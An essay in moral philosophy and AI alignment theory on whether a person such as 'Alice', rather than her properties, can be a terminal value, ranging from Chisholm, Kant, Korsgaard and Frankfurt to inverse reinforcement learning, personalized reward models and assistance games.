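Philosophers disagree about what sort of thing can have final value, or be its "bearer". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* sets out the main answers. Suppose consciousness is good for its own sake. Panayot Butchvarov would say that the good thing is a property, being conscious. Roderick Chisholm would say it is a state of affairs, someone's being conscious, and he would ascribe value even to states of affairs that have never occurred, such as everyone's being happy.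 W. D. Ross thought it was the fact that someone is conscious, which requires that someone actually be conscious. Michael Zimmerman prefers states, understood as particular instances of states of affairs. Miles Tucker thinks that only concrete things, such as lives, can be good in this way, and that abstract states and properties merely model them.

Chisholm's answer seems to suit a planner, which has to compare outcomes that mostly never happen. If only real, concrete things have value, it is unclear what the planner is comparing. Tucker replies that it can compare the value each outcome would have if it came about. This seems right, and it undermines the opening premise of the quick argument. A number assigned to an outcome can represent how much good the outcome would contain, even if the outcome itself is not what is good.

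Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen suggest several motives for insisting that only states have final value. Some are matters of convenience, since logicians have worked out in detail how sentences like "it is good that..." behave, and values are easier to add up if they all belong to the same sort of thing. A more serious motive is the idea that to be valuable is to be worth preferring or promoting, because only states can be preferred or promoted.

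### Valuing a fact for Alice's sake

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think that things can have final value too, and their best-known example is a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. An admirer may value the dress for its own sake because it was Diana's. They argue that a wish to feel connected to Diana may explain how the admirer came to value the dress, but that she doesn't therefore regard it as a means to that feeling. A wilderness untouched by humans can likewise matter to people who could never visit it.

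Someone who thinks that only states have final value can restate these examples in terms of facts. The admirer values the fact that Diana's dress exists, and to value Alice is to value the fact that she exists or fares well. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen answer that this reverses the order of explanation. If it is good that the dress exists, that is because the dress is valuable. Similarly, Tom wants Alice to fare well for her sake, so his concern for that fact comes from his concern for her.

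It is also hard to say whether the translation should pick the fact that the dress exists, that it goes on existing now that it's here, or perhaps only that nobody wilfully destroys it. The choice matters more with people. Elizabeth Anderson, whom Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen quote, describes a gravely ill man for whom the best expression of love may be to wish that he die quickly and mercifully. Loving him therefore can't consist in valuing the fact that he exists. The fact that he fares well is a better candidate, since a quick death may be the best thing left for him. But it is better because we chose it by asking what someone who cared about him would want.

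The reply about sakes is more convincing for Alice than for the dress, because things can be good or bad for Alice, whereas it's unclear what could be good for a dress. Still, a follower of Chisholm could say that "for Alice's sake" just means "because of how Alice fares", which is again a fact about her. Ben Bradley proposes a compromise in which things and states both have value, but of different kinds. If he is right, a planner could use the value of states without contradicting anyone who says that Alice herself is valuable.

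Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen end up with a plural view, on which we prefer and promote states but cherish, protect, respect and love things and people. Anderson goes further and says that only persons and things have ultimate value, and that the value of states derives from theirs. She concludes that consequentialists, who judge acts by the states they lead to, are maximizing something that has only derivative value. This doesn't seem to refute consequentialism, because a consequentialist can agree that the value of persons is more basic and still judge acts by how well persons fare.

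None of this yet gives a particularist a reason to favour Alice over Beth, though. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen themselves hold that the value a thing has in itself depends only on its qualities, so if Alice has such value, Beth has exactly as much. Valuing a thing for its relations doesn't automatically make it irreplaceable either, since a collector may exchange one of Hendrix's guitars for another. So someone can believe both that persons bear final value and that any of them could be replaced without loss of value.

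### A fact about Alice still contains Alice

Even if every terminal value can be translated into a fact or a state, "Alice fares well" and "Beth fares well" are different states that share a property, and a system could value one without valuing the other. A particularist who accepted this translation would only have to reword her view to say that some terminal values are states we can't specify without mentioning Alice.

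To get from there to the property view, someone has to show that states owe their value to the properties in them. Oddie (2014), in *Thinking Globally, Acting Locally*, argues for something close to this. In his example, Oliver and Orlando are rival skiers who each want to win the Olympic gold in the 15km. If they wanted states, they would want different ones, since Oliver would want Oliver to win and Orlando would want Orlando to. Oddie thinks they want the same thing, the property of winning the gold, which each wants to have himself. He calls it a local property because some people can have it while others lack it.

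People also want things that aren't about themselves, such as the survival of a wetland. Oddie covers these with what he calls global properties. For any state S, he defines a property P(S):

X has P(S) if and only if S obtains.

Either everyone has P(S) or no one does. For example, if S is the wetland's survival, then whenever the wetland survives, everyone has the property of being such that it survives.

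If Alice fares well, then Beth and everybody else have the property of being such that Alice fares well. This counts as a property by the definition this debate started from, because more than one thing can have it. But under the swap test, an objective that promotes it still names Alice. So "only properties have final value" can be true while Alice remains irreplaceable. The property view needs the narrower claim that only purely qualitative properties, which Adams calls suchnesses, have final value.

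Oddie offers an argument that would establish the narrower claim. He considers the theory that a thing's value is proportional to its richness, meaning how much complexity it unifies. Two states with the same structure are equally rich. The world in which Alice and Beth have traded places has the same structure as the original, so on this theory it is exactly as good. But anyone who doubts that worlds alike in every quality are equally good will have the same doubt about worlds alike in structure.

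His last case is more useful to the property theorist. An asteroid is about to destroy either your planet or its inhabited twin, which is slightly richer. If states of the world bear the value, it seems you should hope that the asteroid hits you and your family. If local properties bear it, you can fittingly prefer surviving with those closest to you to dying with them. Your counterpart on the other planet can prefer the same property, even though each of you hopes the asteroid hits the other's planet. Both preferences are de se. They let you favour your family because it is yours, which fits the relationship view well, but neither preference specifies a particular person.

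### Ends we produce and ends already there

Kant would object to the quick argument at a different point, because he didn't think every end is something to bring about. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, he distinguishes the ends people set themselves, which are effects of their actions, from persons, who exist as ends in themselves. The effects have only relative worth, since they matter because somebody wants them. A person already exists before anyone acts, and her existence limits what others may do in pursuit of their own ends. In Kant's example, a man who borrows money on a false promise to repay it uses the lender as a mere means, because the lender couldn't possibly agree to be treated that way.

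Kant also thinks we should adopt other people's ends as our own, as far as we can. So treating Alice as an end involves bringing things about, but she isn't one of the things brought about. When Tom makes soup for Alice, he hopes to bring about the soup and her recovery, and he does it for her sake.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen say that persons are never ends, because an end is an objective. Velleman answers that the end of an action is whatever one acts for the sake of, which can be a person, but Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen find this doubtful. Much of the disagreement is over the word "end", and both sides can describe Tom's soup correctly.

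Kant adds that whatever has a price can be replaced by an equivalent, while a person has dignity and so has no equivalent. This claim is weaker than the particularist view, though it sounds similar. It rules out treating Beth's survival as compensation for the loss of Alice. But it gives Tom no reason to love Alice in particular, because Beth has the same dignity for the same reason, her capacity for morality.

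### Are people only places where valuable things happen?

Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian philosopher, thinks utilitarians get the order of value backwards. In *Interview with Christine M. Korsgaard*, she says that on the utilitarian view, people and animals are "just the place where the valuable things happen". *On the Value of People and Animals* explains that if people matter because their lives contain pleasure, then any two lives that contain equal amounts are exchangeable. Peter Singer once argued that it would be all right to kill animals that live wholly in the moment, provided we treated them well and replaced them with others just as happy. He exempted humans because we want our lives to continue. Korsgaard points out that the replacement humans would want that too, and their desire would be satisfied, so the total would be the same.

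On her own view, Alice's pleasures matter because they matter to Alice, and Alice matters. Korsgaard infers that we can't add up goods across people. If I give up a small pleasure today for a larger one tomorrow, I am compensated. If I give it up so that you can have a larger one, nobody is. Suppose Jack would enjoy Jill's convertible more than she does. Taking it from her makes things better for Jack and worse for Jill, and Korsgaard denies that it makes things better on the whole. (A utilitarian reply in *Separateness of Persons* is that whoever needs the help is also an individual with only one life to live.)

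Utilitarians have tried to answer the charge that they care about pleasures and not people. Wilson (2006), in *Respect of Utilitarianism*, argues that pleasures are states of individuals, so anyone who values a pleasure thereby values the individual. This does not seem to follow, since I can value the warmth of my bath without valuing the water for its own sake.

Chappell's *Value Receptacles* gives a better answer by distinguishing utilitarians who simply want more pleasure in the world from "welfarists", who think pleasure is good because it is good for whoever feels it. If both became convinced that some pain of Bob's was in itself good for Bob, the welfarist would stop wanting to relieve it for its own sake. The other utilitarian would still want to, because that desire was never based on Bob's interests. So a welfarist utilitarian can accept Korsgaard's view that the value of pleasure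 is explained by the person who feels it.

Chappell then takes up replaceability. Connie has enough anti-venom to save one of two poison victims, and total welfare will be the same whichever she saves. She is as indifferent as if choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. Chappell agrees that something is badly wrong with Connie, because he thinks she has only one final end, total welfare, and values each victim as a means to it. A better utilitarian would have a separate final end for each person's welfare, all with equal weight. She might still toss a coin, but she would feel torn and would later regret the death for the victim's own sake.

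This answers the complaint that utilitarians must see people as interchangeable containers. It doesn't answer Korsgaard's objection about Jill's convertible, because Chappell's utilitarian still takes the car, though with regret. It also has difficulty with people one can't single out. Connie can't have a desire about Harry in particular if she has never heard of him, so Chappell gives her a general concern for unknown people as a placeholder. With people who may never exist, the placeholder stands in for nobody, and Chappell admits that concern for them has to be more impersonal.

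Chappell's view also shows a limit of the swap test. If we add Alice's welfare and Beth's as two separate ends with equal weight, the score stays the same when they trade places, just as it does for Connie's single end. So the test detects an objective that favours someone but misses one that values each person separately and equally. If the ends cover everyone the choice could affect, the two utilitarians will also rank every option the same way.

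### What a score can hold

A score over outcomes can therefore include much of what valuing Alice involves, such as her survival, her welfare and whether she gets what she wants, and it can be about her alone. Respect is harder to include. Suppose each lie told to Alice lowers the score by 10. Her nephew is about to tell her two lies about her money, and the system can prevent this by telling her one itself. The system lies to her, because its one lie lowers the score by 10 and the nephew's two would lower it by 20. Under Kant's limit, the system may not lie to her even to prevent her nephew's lies.

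The engineers could count only the system's own lies in the score, but then it would lie to her today to avoid lying twice next week. They could instead give the lowest possible score to any outcome in which the system lies to her now, or rule out every plan that includes a lie and rank the rest. Either might produce the right behaviour. But in the first case the engineers have worked out what respect requires and then written a score to match, and in the second the limit isn't part of the score.

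Acting for Alice's sake is even harder to identify in an objective's numerical scores. If Tom wants Alice to survive for her sake, he can stop wanting this once living any longer would be worse for her than dying, and still care about her just as much. A machine whose terminal value is her survival has no reason to stop. Engineers can fix this case by scoring her good instead of her survival, so that the machine stops when Tom does. But they would have to know in advance what her good consists of, while Tom can still be finding out.

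## Regress, circularity and where justification stops

Tom wants to find out what would be good for Alice, and someone may ask him why he cares. If he mentions her kindness, it can look as though kindness is what he really values. If he can't mention anything, it can look as though he has no reason to care. A property theorist can turn this into an argument that no person is ever a terminal value:

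1. To value something for its own sake, we need a reason to value it.
2. A reason to value something cites one of its properties.
3. What we value for its own sake is whatever our reason cites.
4. So what we value for its own sake is always a property and never a person.

The step from the reason to the terminal value is doubtful. Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, warns against confusing whether we value a thing as an end or a means with whether its goodness depends on some condition. People who confuse the two will conclude that anything whose goodness depends on its being pleasant is a mere means to pleasure. A man who loves walking by the river might give it up if the walks became miserable, but it doesn't follow that he walks for a sensation he would just as happily get from a pill. He wants the walk itself, on condition that it's pleasant. Tom may likewise value Alice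 on condition that she is kind, without treating her as a means of getting kindness.

This blocks the conclusion, but Beth is kind too, so Tom's reason doesn't favour Alice over her. If he still insists on Alice, he again seems to have no reason. The property theorist can therefore give up the doubtful step and still complain that valuing Alice in particular is groundless. That complaint is fair only if there is a reason for valuing the properties themselves.

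### Why value happiness?

Yudkowsky gives an example of a chain of reasons in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. Someone wants to ban guns in order to reduce crime, and wants to reduce crime for the sake of human lives and happiness. Suppose we go on and ask why happiness is worth having. We might give a new reason each time, perhaps that happiness helps people to flourish, that flourishing fulfils their nature, and so on without end. We might go round in a circle, answering that happiness is good because people want it, and that getting what they want is good because it makes them happy. Or we might stop, and say that happiness is simply worth having. (Ancient sceptics used the same three outcomes against anyone who claimed to have justified a belief.)

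Most people who value happiness have no further reason for valuing it, but the argument against valuing a person for her own sake requires one. If they had a further reason, it would cite some other property, which would become the terminal value instead and would need a reason of its own. So the argument rules out valuing anything for its own sake, including happiness.

### Aristotle and Frankfurt

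Aristotle argues in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that we can't choose everything for the sake of something else, because the process would go on to infinity and our desire would be "empty and vain". Frankfurt (2005) similarly argues in *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right* that a person whose goals were all intermediate could keep busy but would have no sense of having achieved anything.

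Aristotle goes on to speak of a single end for which we desire everything else, and calls it the chief good. The regress alone doesn't establish a single end, because every chain could end somewhere without all of them ending in the same thing. One of Tom's chains could end in happiness and another in Alice. Scholars disagree about whether Aristotle mistakenly inferred a single end from the regress, since his sentence begins with "if".

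Aristotle's regress also concerns what we want things *for*. Once Tom wants Alice's good for its own sake, his desire isn't empty, even if he can't say why her good is worth wanting. But asking him to justify that end can start another regress, and Frankfurt describes one. Some differences are trivial, so a thing is important only if it makes an important difference, and we can't tell whether it does unless we already know what is important. Frankfurt thinks that only what somebody cares about can end this regress. Vitamins were important to the ancient Greeks, who had never heard of them, because the Greeks cared about their health.

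In *The Reasons of Love*, Frankfurt finds a circle in the question of how to live. We need criteria to compare ways of living, but anyone who has settled on the criteria has already answered the question, because the answer is to live in whatever way best satisfies them. *Systematically inchoate questions* (Shawn 2018), a discussion on a philosophy forum, opens with the passage. One participant dismisses it as a version of Meno's paradox, which asks how anyone can look for a thing without already knowing what it is. The comparison suggests that we can begin with rough criteria and improve them as we go. This reply leaves Frankfurt's point intact, because he needs only that we begin from something we already care about, and we would still be doing so.

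He doesn't show that we have to begin from persons. His list of things people can love includes a quality of experience and a moral ideal, so someone who begins by caring about happiness also fits his account.

One of Frankfurt's examples is harder for the property view. He thinks most of us want projects because we intend to go on living and would rather not be bored, whereas Bernard Williams thought that a person's projects give him his reason to go on living. When a man defends his life, we accept that he had a reason without asking about his projects or how much his life was worth. So nearly everyone seems to have a terminal value that concerns one particular life and doesn't depend on its merits. The property theorist can answer that this value is de se, meaning that each of us wants to have the property of surviving, which anyone can have. That may be right, but we don't think a man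 needs a further reason for refusing to let an exact duplicate live in his place.

### Korsgaard's regress

Korsgaard looks for a stopping point that isn't just whatever someone happens to care about. Suppose Tom takes up the cello. Playing it is good for him to do partly because he has chosen it, so its goodness depends on a condition. Korsgaard asks what that condition depends on, and repeats the question until she reaches something that depends on nothing further. She concludes, in a passage Ridge quotes in *Why Must We Treat Humanity with Respect?*, that the condition of anything's being good is "rational nature, or the power of rational choice", and that rational nature must therefore be an end in itself.

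*Valuing humanity* sets out a version that starts from practical identities, which are roles such as friend or teacher under which people value themselves. You can't think that having such an identity is valuable unless you think your life as a rational agent is valuable, and to think so is to value your humanity. At most, this shows that Tom must value his own humanity. Korsgaard accepts that she needs a further step to show that he must value anyone else's.

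Erkan (2025), in *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value*, describes Korsgaard's regress in terms closer to Frankfurt's. In this account, to value a goal of one's own is to commit oneself to it, or to form a care, and this care depends on the valuer's ability to confer value. Frankfurt would stop the regress at the care, while Korsgaard continues it to the ability on which the care depends.

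This last step may not work. A registrar can make two people married without being married herself, so the power to make things valuable might not itself be valuable. Korsgaard, in *Valuing Our Humanity*, recalls that she first took her argument to show that humanity has something like intrinsic value, but later decided that for Kant nothing has value unless someone confers it. If so, we also confer humanity's value, and the regress doesn't uncover a value that existed before anyone valued anything. Timmermann (2006), in *Value without regress*, denies that Kant's text contains the regress. On his reading, Kant only surveys the candidates for an objective end, and wisely doesn't claim that conferring value is what makes people special.

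Even if Korsgaard is right, the regress ends in something that Alice and Beth share, just as they share dignity in Kant's sense, so it gives Tom no reason to prefer Alice.

### If happiness needs no reason, does Alice?

The particularist can argue from parity:

1. Anyone who values something for its own sake, and whose reasons neither run on forever nor go in a circle, values something without a further reason.
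2. So the lack of a further reason doesn't disqualify a terminal value.
3. So it doesn't disqualify Alice.

This succeeds against anyone who stops at happiness and objects that Tom has no reason for stopping at Alice. But it only removes an objection; it doesn't make every stopping point equally good. Hume claimed that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. Frankfurt agrees that this preference involves no logical mistake, but thinks we'd be right to call a man who has it crazy, because he is prepared to choose something we couldn't bring ourselves to choose.

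The property theorist's best reply is that stopping at Alice is arbitrary in one more way than stopping at happiness. Someone who stops at happiness can't say why happiness matters, but she counts Beth's happiness just as she counts Alice's, and she can apply the same standard to people she has never met. Tom, who stops at Alice, can't say why Alice matters, and he also treats Alice and Beth differently without being able to point to a difference between them.

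Being general isn't enough to make a stopping point reasonable, though. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) quotes Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains normally, except that he doesn't care about any that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain next Wednesday. His rule names no person and treats all future Tuesdays alike, yet it's a much stranger place to stop than Alice. The property theorist can accept this, because he only needs to claim that a good stopping point must be general.

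The particularist should deny that claim. Tom can love Alice more than Beth without judging that Alice deserves more, just as a mother can care more about her own child than about the one next door. He can therefore treat like cases alike in his judgments even if he doesn't in his love. This seems a good answer for a friend, but it wouldn't help a judge or a triage nurse, who ought to have a reason for every difference in how she treats people.

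The particularist might add that it's rational to choose between equals. A shopper who wants soup and sees two identical tins just takes one. But she'd let you exchange it for the other at the till, whereas Tom won't exchange Alice for Beth. The need to pick somebody may explain how he became friends with Alice, but it doesn't justify his refusing Beth afterwards.

### "Because she is Alice"

Suppose Tom gives up looking for reasons and says that he loves Alice because she is Alice. This seems empty as a justification, as Kolodny said of "She is Jane", because it is equally true that Beth is Beth. But it isn't circular, because "Alice" doesn't mean "the woman I love", and people who don't love her call her Alice too.

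But Tom has still ruled out that he loves whoever is funniest, or whoever lives at number 12, and has told us not to expect a description that would settle whom he loves. McKeever (2019), in *What Can We Learn about Romantic Love from Harry Frankfurt's Account*, explains this with Frankfurt's distinction between what makes a person describable and what makes her nameable. A duplicate of Alice would share everything that makes her describable but wouldn't be the person we name. If we love people as nameable, we can't give a reason for loving them beyond "because they are them".

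McKeever points out that when we ask someone why he loves a person, we often accept "I just do." We don't accept it from someone who hates or admires a person, because we expect him to say what is hateful or admirable about her. We also can't argue a friend into loving someone by listing her virtues, though we might get him to admire her. This is good evidence that people treat a name as a legitimate place to stop when justifying love. It's weaker evidence that they are right to, since the lover might be responding to qualities too fine-grained for him to put into words.

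It also matters what we ask Tom to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes what justifies loving a person rather than not loving her, what justifies coming to love her rather than someone else, and what justifies continuing to love her after she has changed. Velleman thinks Alice's rational nature justifies loving her rather than not. He thinks only causes, such as how they met, explain why Tom loves her rather than someone else and why he goes on loving her. Kieran Setiya agrees that something justifies loving her rather than not, but thinks it is her humanity, which doesn't require her to be rational.

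If they are right, "Because she is Alice" is a bad answer to why anyone may love her, but a fair way to say that nothing further justifies Tom's loving her rather than Beth.

### Larger circles and endless chains

A coherentist thinks a value is justified by how well it fits with our other values and beliefs, so she doesn't mind if the reasons lead back to where they began. Tom's love for Alice fits with his promises to her, his memories and his opinion that friends should be loyal. On this view, he can justify his love without one reason that supports all the others.

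However, coherence alone can't justify favouring Alice over Beth. If we swap their names throughout everything Tom believes and values, the new set is exactly as coherent as the old one. Something other than coherence has to decide between the two sets, and the obvious candidate is the fact that Alice, not Beth, was at the hospital on the night his father died. But then his history with Alice justifies valuing her, which suits the relationship view better than the particularist one. Someone who values happiness for everyone doesn't have this problem, because swapping the names doesn't change her values.

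An infinitist thinks that reasons can go on forever without repeating. She can answer Aristotle's objection to wanting everything for the sake of something else, because Tom can want Alice's good for its own sake and also have endless reasons why it is worth wanting. But infinitism doesn't save the argument that Tom values only Alice's properties. If we value whatever our reasons cite instead of what they are reasons for, then each new reason replaces what we value with something else, and an infinitist values nothing for its own sake. If she rejects that rule, then citing one of Alice's properties as a reason doesn't show that Tom values the property instead of Alice.

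Yudkowsky defends a kind of loop in justification in a 2008 essay, *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, on the site Read the Sequences. He asks why he should trust Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest theory that fits the facts. It has worked before, but expecting it to keep working assumes that the future will be like the past. Evidence alone can't settle such questions. Suppose you draw nine balls from an urn and three are red. The chance that the next ball is red is 4/11 if you began by assuming that the maker had picked the proportion of red at random, but 7/11 if you began by assuming that the urn held ten red and ten white balls. Yudkowsky also imagines creatures who expect whatever has happened most often to stop happening, and who justify this rule by the fact that it has always failed before.

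In his view, we should keep examining our assumptions rather than accept one and stop asking, but we have to do it with minds that already rely on them. This differs from the circularity of a sheet of paper on which someone has written that everything on the sheet is true and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. Nothing about how the sheet was written would make it likely to be right about helium, whereas natural selection would have eliminated minds that were hopeless at learning from experience.

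Yudkowsky writes about beliefs, and it isn't clear how much carries over to values. We can ask whether a way of forming beliefs tends to produce true ones. Unless there are facts about what is worth valuing, we can't ask the same about Tom's love for Alice, and knowing how he came to love her won't tell us whether he has got anything right. As with beliefs, Tom can examine his love without first setting aside everything he cares about, but he has to use his other values to do it. A utilitarian examining her concern for happiness is in the same position.

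### Specifying, explaining and justifying a goal

Much of the puzzle comes from expecting one answer to specify, explain and justify a goal. Specifying a goal means saying what would achieve it, explaining it means saying how someone came to have it, and justifying it means giving a reason for having it. "Alice's welfare" specifies a goal once we know who Alice is and what welfare consists of. Tom might have that goal because a teacher sat him next to Alice at school, as their surnames were close in the alphabet. This explains their friendship, but nobody would offer it as a reason why Alice is worth loving.

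A machine needs only a specified goal. Yudkowsky's decision system has no place for a reason why the sister's survival scores 1. If an engineer added such a reason, the system would give her the penicillin as before.

The philosopher Bostrom generalizes this in his orthogonality thesis, which is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may not have the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent one that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Otherwise, a highly intelligent system could want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. This goal concerns a particular island, so sand on an exact duplicate of Boracay wouldn't count. If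 such a system is possible, then so is one whose goal is Alice's welfare.

Someone might object that a sufficiently intelligent system would discover that it had no reason to favour Alice, and would stop. Bostrom's answer is to separate intelligence from a richer idea of rationality. Parfit's man may be irrational to ignore his Tuesdays, but he could still be excellent at planning. Even if there are moral facts that would move anyone who fully understood them, a system might plan superbly and lack whatever ability it takes to understand them. So the regress limits which goals we can endorse, and it doesn't limit which goals engineers can build into a machine. (Bostrom adds that his thesis is about what is possible, and that giving a system a chosen goal may still be very hard in practice.)

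### When a system treats its goal as evidence

Justification does affect what a system does if it treats its present objective as evidence of something further. In an assistance game, for instance, a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing at the start what they are. Suppose the system at number 12 wants to do whatever its engineers intended. It gives a probability of 0.6 to their having meant it to serve Alice herself, and 0.4 to their having meant whoever lives at number 12. It then overhears an engineer remark that nobody could justify favouring Alice over another resident. The system thinks there was a 0.2 chance of hearing this if the engineers meant Alice, and a 0.9 chance if they meant the resident. By Bayes' rule, the probability that they meant Alice becomes

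(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.12 / 0.48 = 0.25

If Alice moves to Lisbon, the system will now probably stay and look after the new resident. A system whose utility function scored Alice's welfare would have kept working for Alice after the same remark.

The remark mattered only because the system assumed that its engineers would be unlikely to want something they couldn't justify. That assumption would be a poor one if Alice's children had built the system. They might readily admit that their mother is no more deserving than the woman next door, and still want the system to look after her and nobody else. The two chances would then be about equal, and the probability would stay near 0.6.

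Bostrom describes another exception: an agent may have a final goal about its own goals, such as being motivated by compassion. An agent could similarly want to have only goals that it can justify. It would then have a motive to stop valuing Alice for her own sake if it found no reason to favour her, but it would also have to stop valuing happiness if it demanded a further reason for that.

Both systems still have a goal that they don't treat as provisional. The first system's goal is to do what its engineers intended, and the second's is to have justified goals. If we keep asking either system why it has that goal, it will run out of reasons, repeat itself or keep giving new reasons forever. The first system's goal may even be about particular people, if the system would refuse to work for a different team with exactly the same intentions.

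## How value learning specifies whom a goal is about

An engineer who wants a machine to work for Alice could write her welfare into its utility function. In value learning, the machine learns its goal from data instead. The goal can then include Alice only if the method allows goals to refer to a particular person, which some methods do not, and the data identify her as that person.

### Features that track identity

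Inverse reinforcement learning starts from someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make sense of it. A common version describes each state s of the world by a list of features, φ(s), and scores the state by a weighted sum:

R(s) = w · φ(s)

The engineers choose the features, and the system learns the weights w. Suppose the features are the welfare of whoever lives at number 12 and the welfare of whoever lives at number 14. In the example used for the swap test, these were 9 and 4, and they are still 9 and 4 after Alice and Beth trade places. In general, if φ(πs) = φ(s) for every exchange π of two people, then

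R(πs) = w · φ(πs) = w · φ(s) = R(s)

No amount of data can then teach the system to value Alice herself, because no choice of weights would express that goal.

We could add Alice's welfare as a third feature. But if Alice lived at number 12 throughout training, the first and third features always had the same value. A system with weights (1, 0, 0) values the resident, one with (0, 0, 1) values Alice, and one with (0.5, 0, 0.5) gives each half weight, but all three give every training state the same score. Suppose Alice then moves to Lisbon, where her welfare is 3, and the new resident's welfare is 8. The three systems now give scores of 8, 3 and 5.5. Many fitting methods penalize large weights, and one that penalizes their squares would produce the even split, because 0.5² + 0.5² is less than 1². The resulting system would give Alice and the new resident half weight each, even if nobody it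 learned from had such a goal.

A system can also learn its own features. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a DeepMind game-playing agent that represented some game states close together because they had similar value, even though they looked different, and placed states that looked alike but differed in value further apart. A learner like this would probably not learn to distinguish Alice from Beth unless its rewards depended on which of them it was dealing with.

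Even with the right features, a reward function records how much someone values an outcome but not why, as de Font-Reaulx points out in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025). If Miriam gets a flu vaccine, a system might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, when she only wants to avoid the flu. His proposal is to calculate the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

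Here r(o) is the value o has for its own sake, and Impact(o, x) is the difference o makes to the expected value of a further outcome x.

Let o be the resident of number 12 being well, and suppose Alice's daughter cares about this only for Alice's sake, so that r(o) = 0. Alice's being well is worth 10 to her daughter, and Alice's being unwell is worth 0. While Alice is the resident, V(o) = 10. Once Alice is in Lisbon, the resident's health no longer affects Alice's, so V(o) = 0. A system that had learned only that V(o) = 10 would keep looking after whoever lived at number 12, while one that had also learned that this value came from Alice's being well would stop.

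### Names in text

To train a chatbot, engineers often ask people which of two responses they prefer and fit a reward model that predicts their choices. The standard formula, named after Bradley and Terry, is

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻ | x) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where x is the prompt, y⁺ and y⁻ are the responses, r is the reward, and σ turns any number into a probability. Nothing in the formula stands for a person, so Alice can enter only through the text. If the prompts mention Alice and the raters keep preferring responses that put her first, the reward can come to depend on her name. But many women are called Alice. Unless the text makes clear which of them it means, the reward model may favour them all, and being called Alice is a property.

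Pooling the raters' choices also tends to remove individuals. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal response to a casual one and another who prefers the reverse. A shared reward model averages the two preferences and gives both responses about the same score. Partiality would cancel in the same way. If one rater always puts Alice ahead of Beth because Alice is her mother, and another always puts Beth ahead of Alice because Beth is hers, the best fit scores the two women equally. Averaging doesn't remove the raters' shared tendency to put their own mothers first. A reward model could learn that rule if the text identified whose mother was whose, but the rule is de se and doesn't name any particular person.

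Engineers can also write values out in words, as they do in the "constitutions" that guide some language models. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) object in *Full-Stack Alignment* that this approach doesn't commit anyone to a view of what values are or how they are structured. But it does let an engineer write "Look after Alice". The model still has to work out which Alice the engineer meant, and whether he meant Alice herself or whoever lived at number 12 when he wrote it.

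### Personalized reward models

A personalized reward model, r(x, y, u), has a third input u for the user. Lee and colleagues work with the form

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y)

where φ scores a response for qualities such as conciseness and formality, and w_u holds the weights that one user gives them. Suppose Alice's weights are 0.8 for conciseness and 0.2 for formality. A response that scores 0.9 and 0.1 on these qualities gets a reward of 0.74 from her, but only 0.26 from someone with the opposite weights.

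The system of Lee and colleagues stores the weights for users who took part in training and looks them up. This works rather like a name. Row 4071 belongs to Alice's account whatever she is like, and it stays hers even if engineers revise its numbers as her tastes change. For a new user, the system computes the weights from a few of the user's comparisons, which works like a description. If Beth makes the same comparisons as Alice, she gets the same weights.

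Strictly, though, row 4071 refers to an account, not a woman. When Alice and Beth trade places in the swap test, Beth gets Alice's account along with everything else, so the score doesn't change. It would change if we exchanged the two accounts and left the women where they were. "The resident of number 12" likewise referred to a particular house.

Recent work relies heavily on descriptions, largely because engineers have so little data on each person. In PRISM, a dataset that Lee and colleagues use, users have 5.7 conversations on average. *P-GenRM* (2026) clusters users' preferences and uses the clusters to help with new users who have given little feedback. The "personalised" models in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) are fitted to groups of raters rather than individuals. *From Correctness to Preference* (2026) does more to distinguish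 individuals, using a training objective that pushes different users' vectors apart. But it computes each vector from the user's profile, so two users with identical profiles would still get the same one.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well reward models predict what a particular user wants. It paired responses of fairly similar general quality, one that met the user's own criteria and one that violated them. Human raters gave the first kind at least 4.84 out of 5 for meeting the criteria, and the second kind at most 1.49. The best reward model, Gemini-3-Flash, picked the right response 75.94% of the time in its best topic area. It did so without seeing the user's profile, and Ma and colleagues attribute this to an overlap between personal criteria and what people like in general.

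Ma and colleagues also tested models built for personalization. They had to adapt some that normally learn from several queries per user, because the benchmark has only one per user. None did as well as Gemini-3-Flash, and one, PAL, performed at about chance. These results are weak evidence of how such models would do with more data on each person. Even a perfect score on the benchmark would show only that a model could fit one user's criteria, which another user might share.

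These models also personalize what counts as a good response, but not necessarily who benefits from it. If Carol borrows Alice's account, she gets answers written to Alice's taste, and the reward is just as high if Alice never reads them. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) comes closer to being about Alice, because its reward is a prediction of how a specific user with a fixed history would respond. The predictions correlated with users' actual ratings at 0.70. But the model predicts from the history, so it would make the same predictions for anyone with Alice's history. It also predicts how Alice would respond to an item, which is different from how well she fares.

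### Assistance games

In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and their co-authors gave the person a place of her own, in what researchers now call an assistance game. A human H and a robot act in the same world and receive the same payoff,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

which depends on the state, on what each of them does, and on a parameter θ that describes what H wants. H knows θ. The robot doesn't, so it has to infer θ from H's behaviour.

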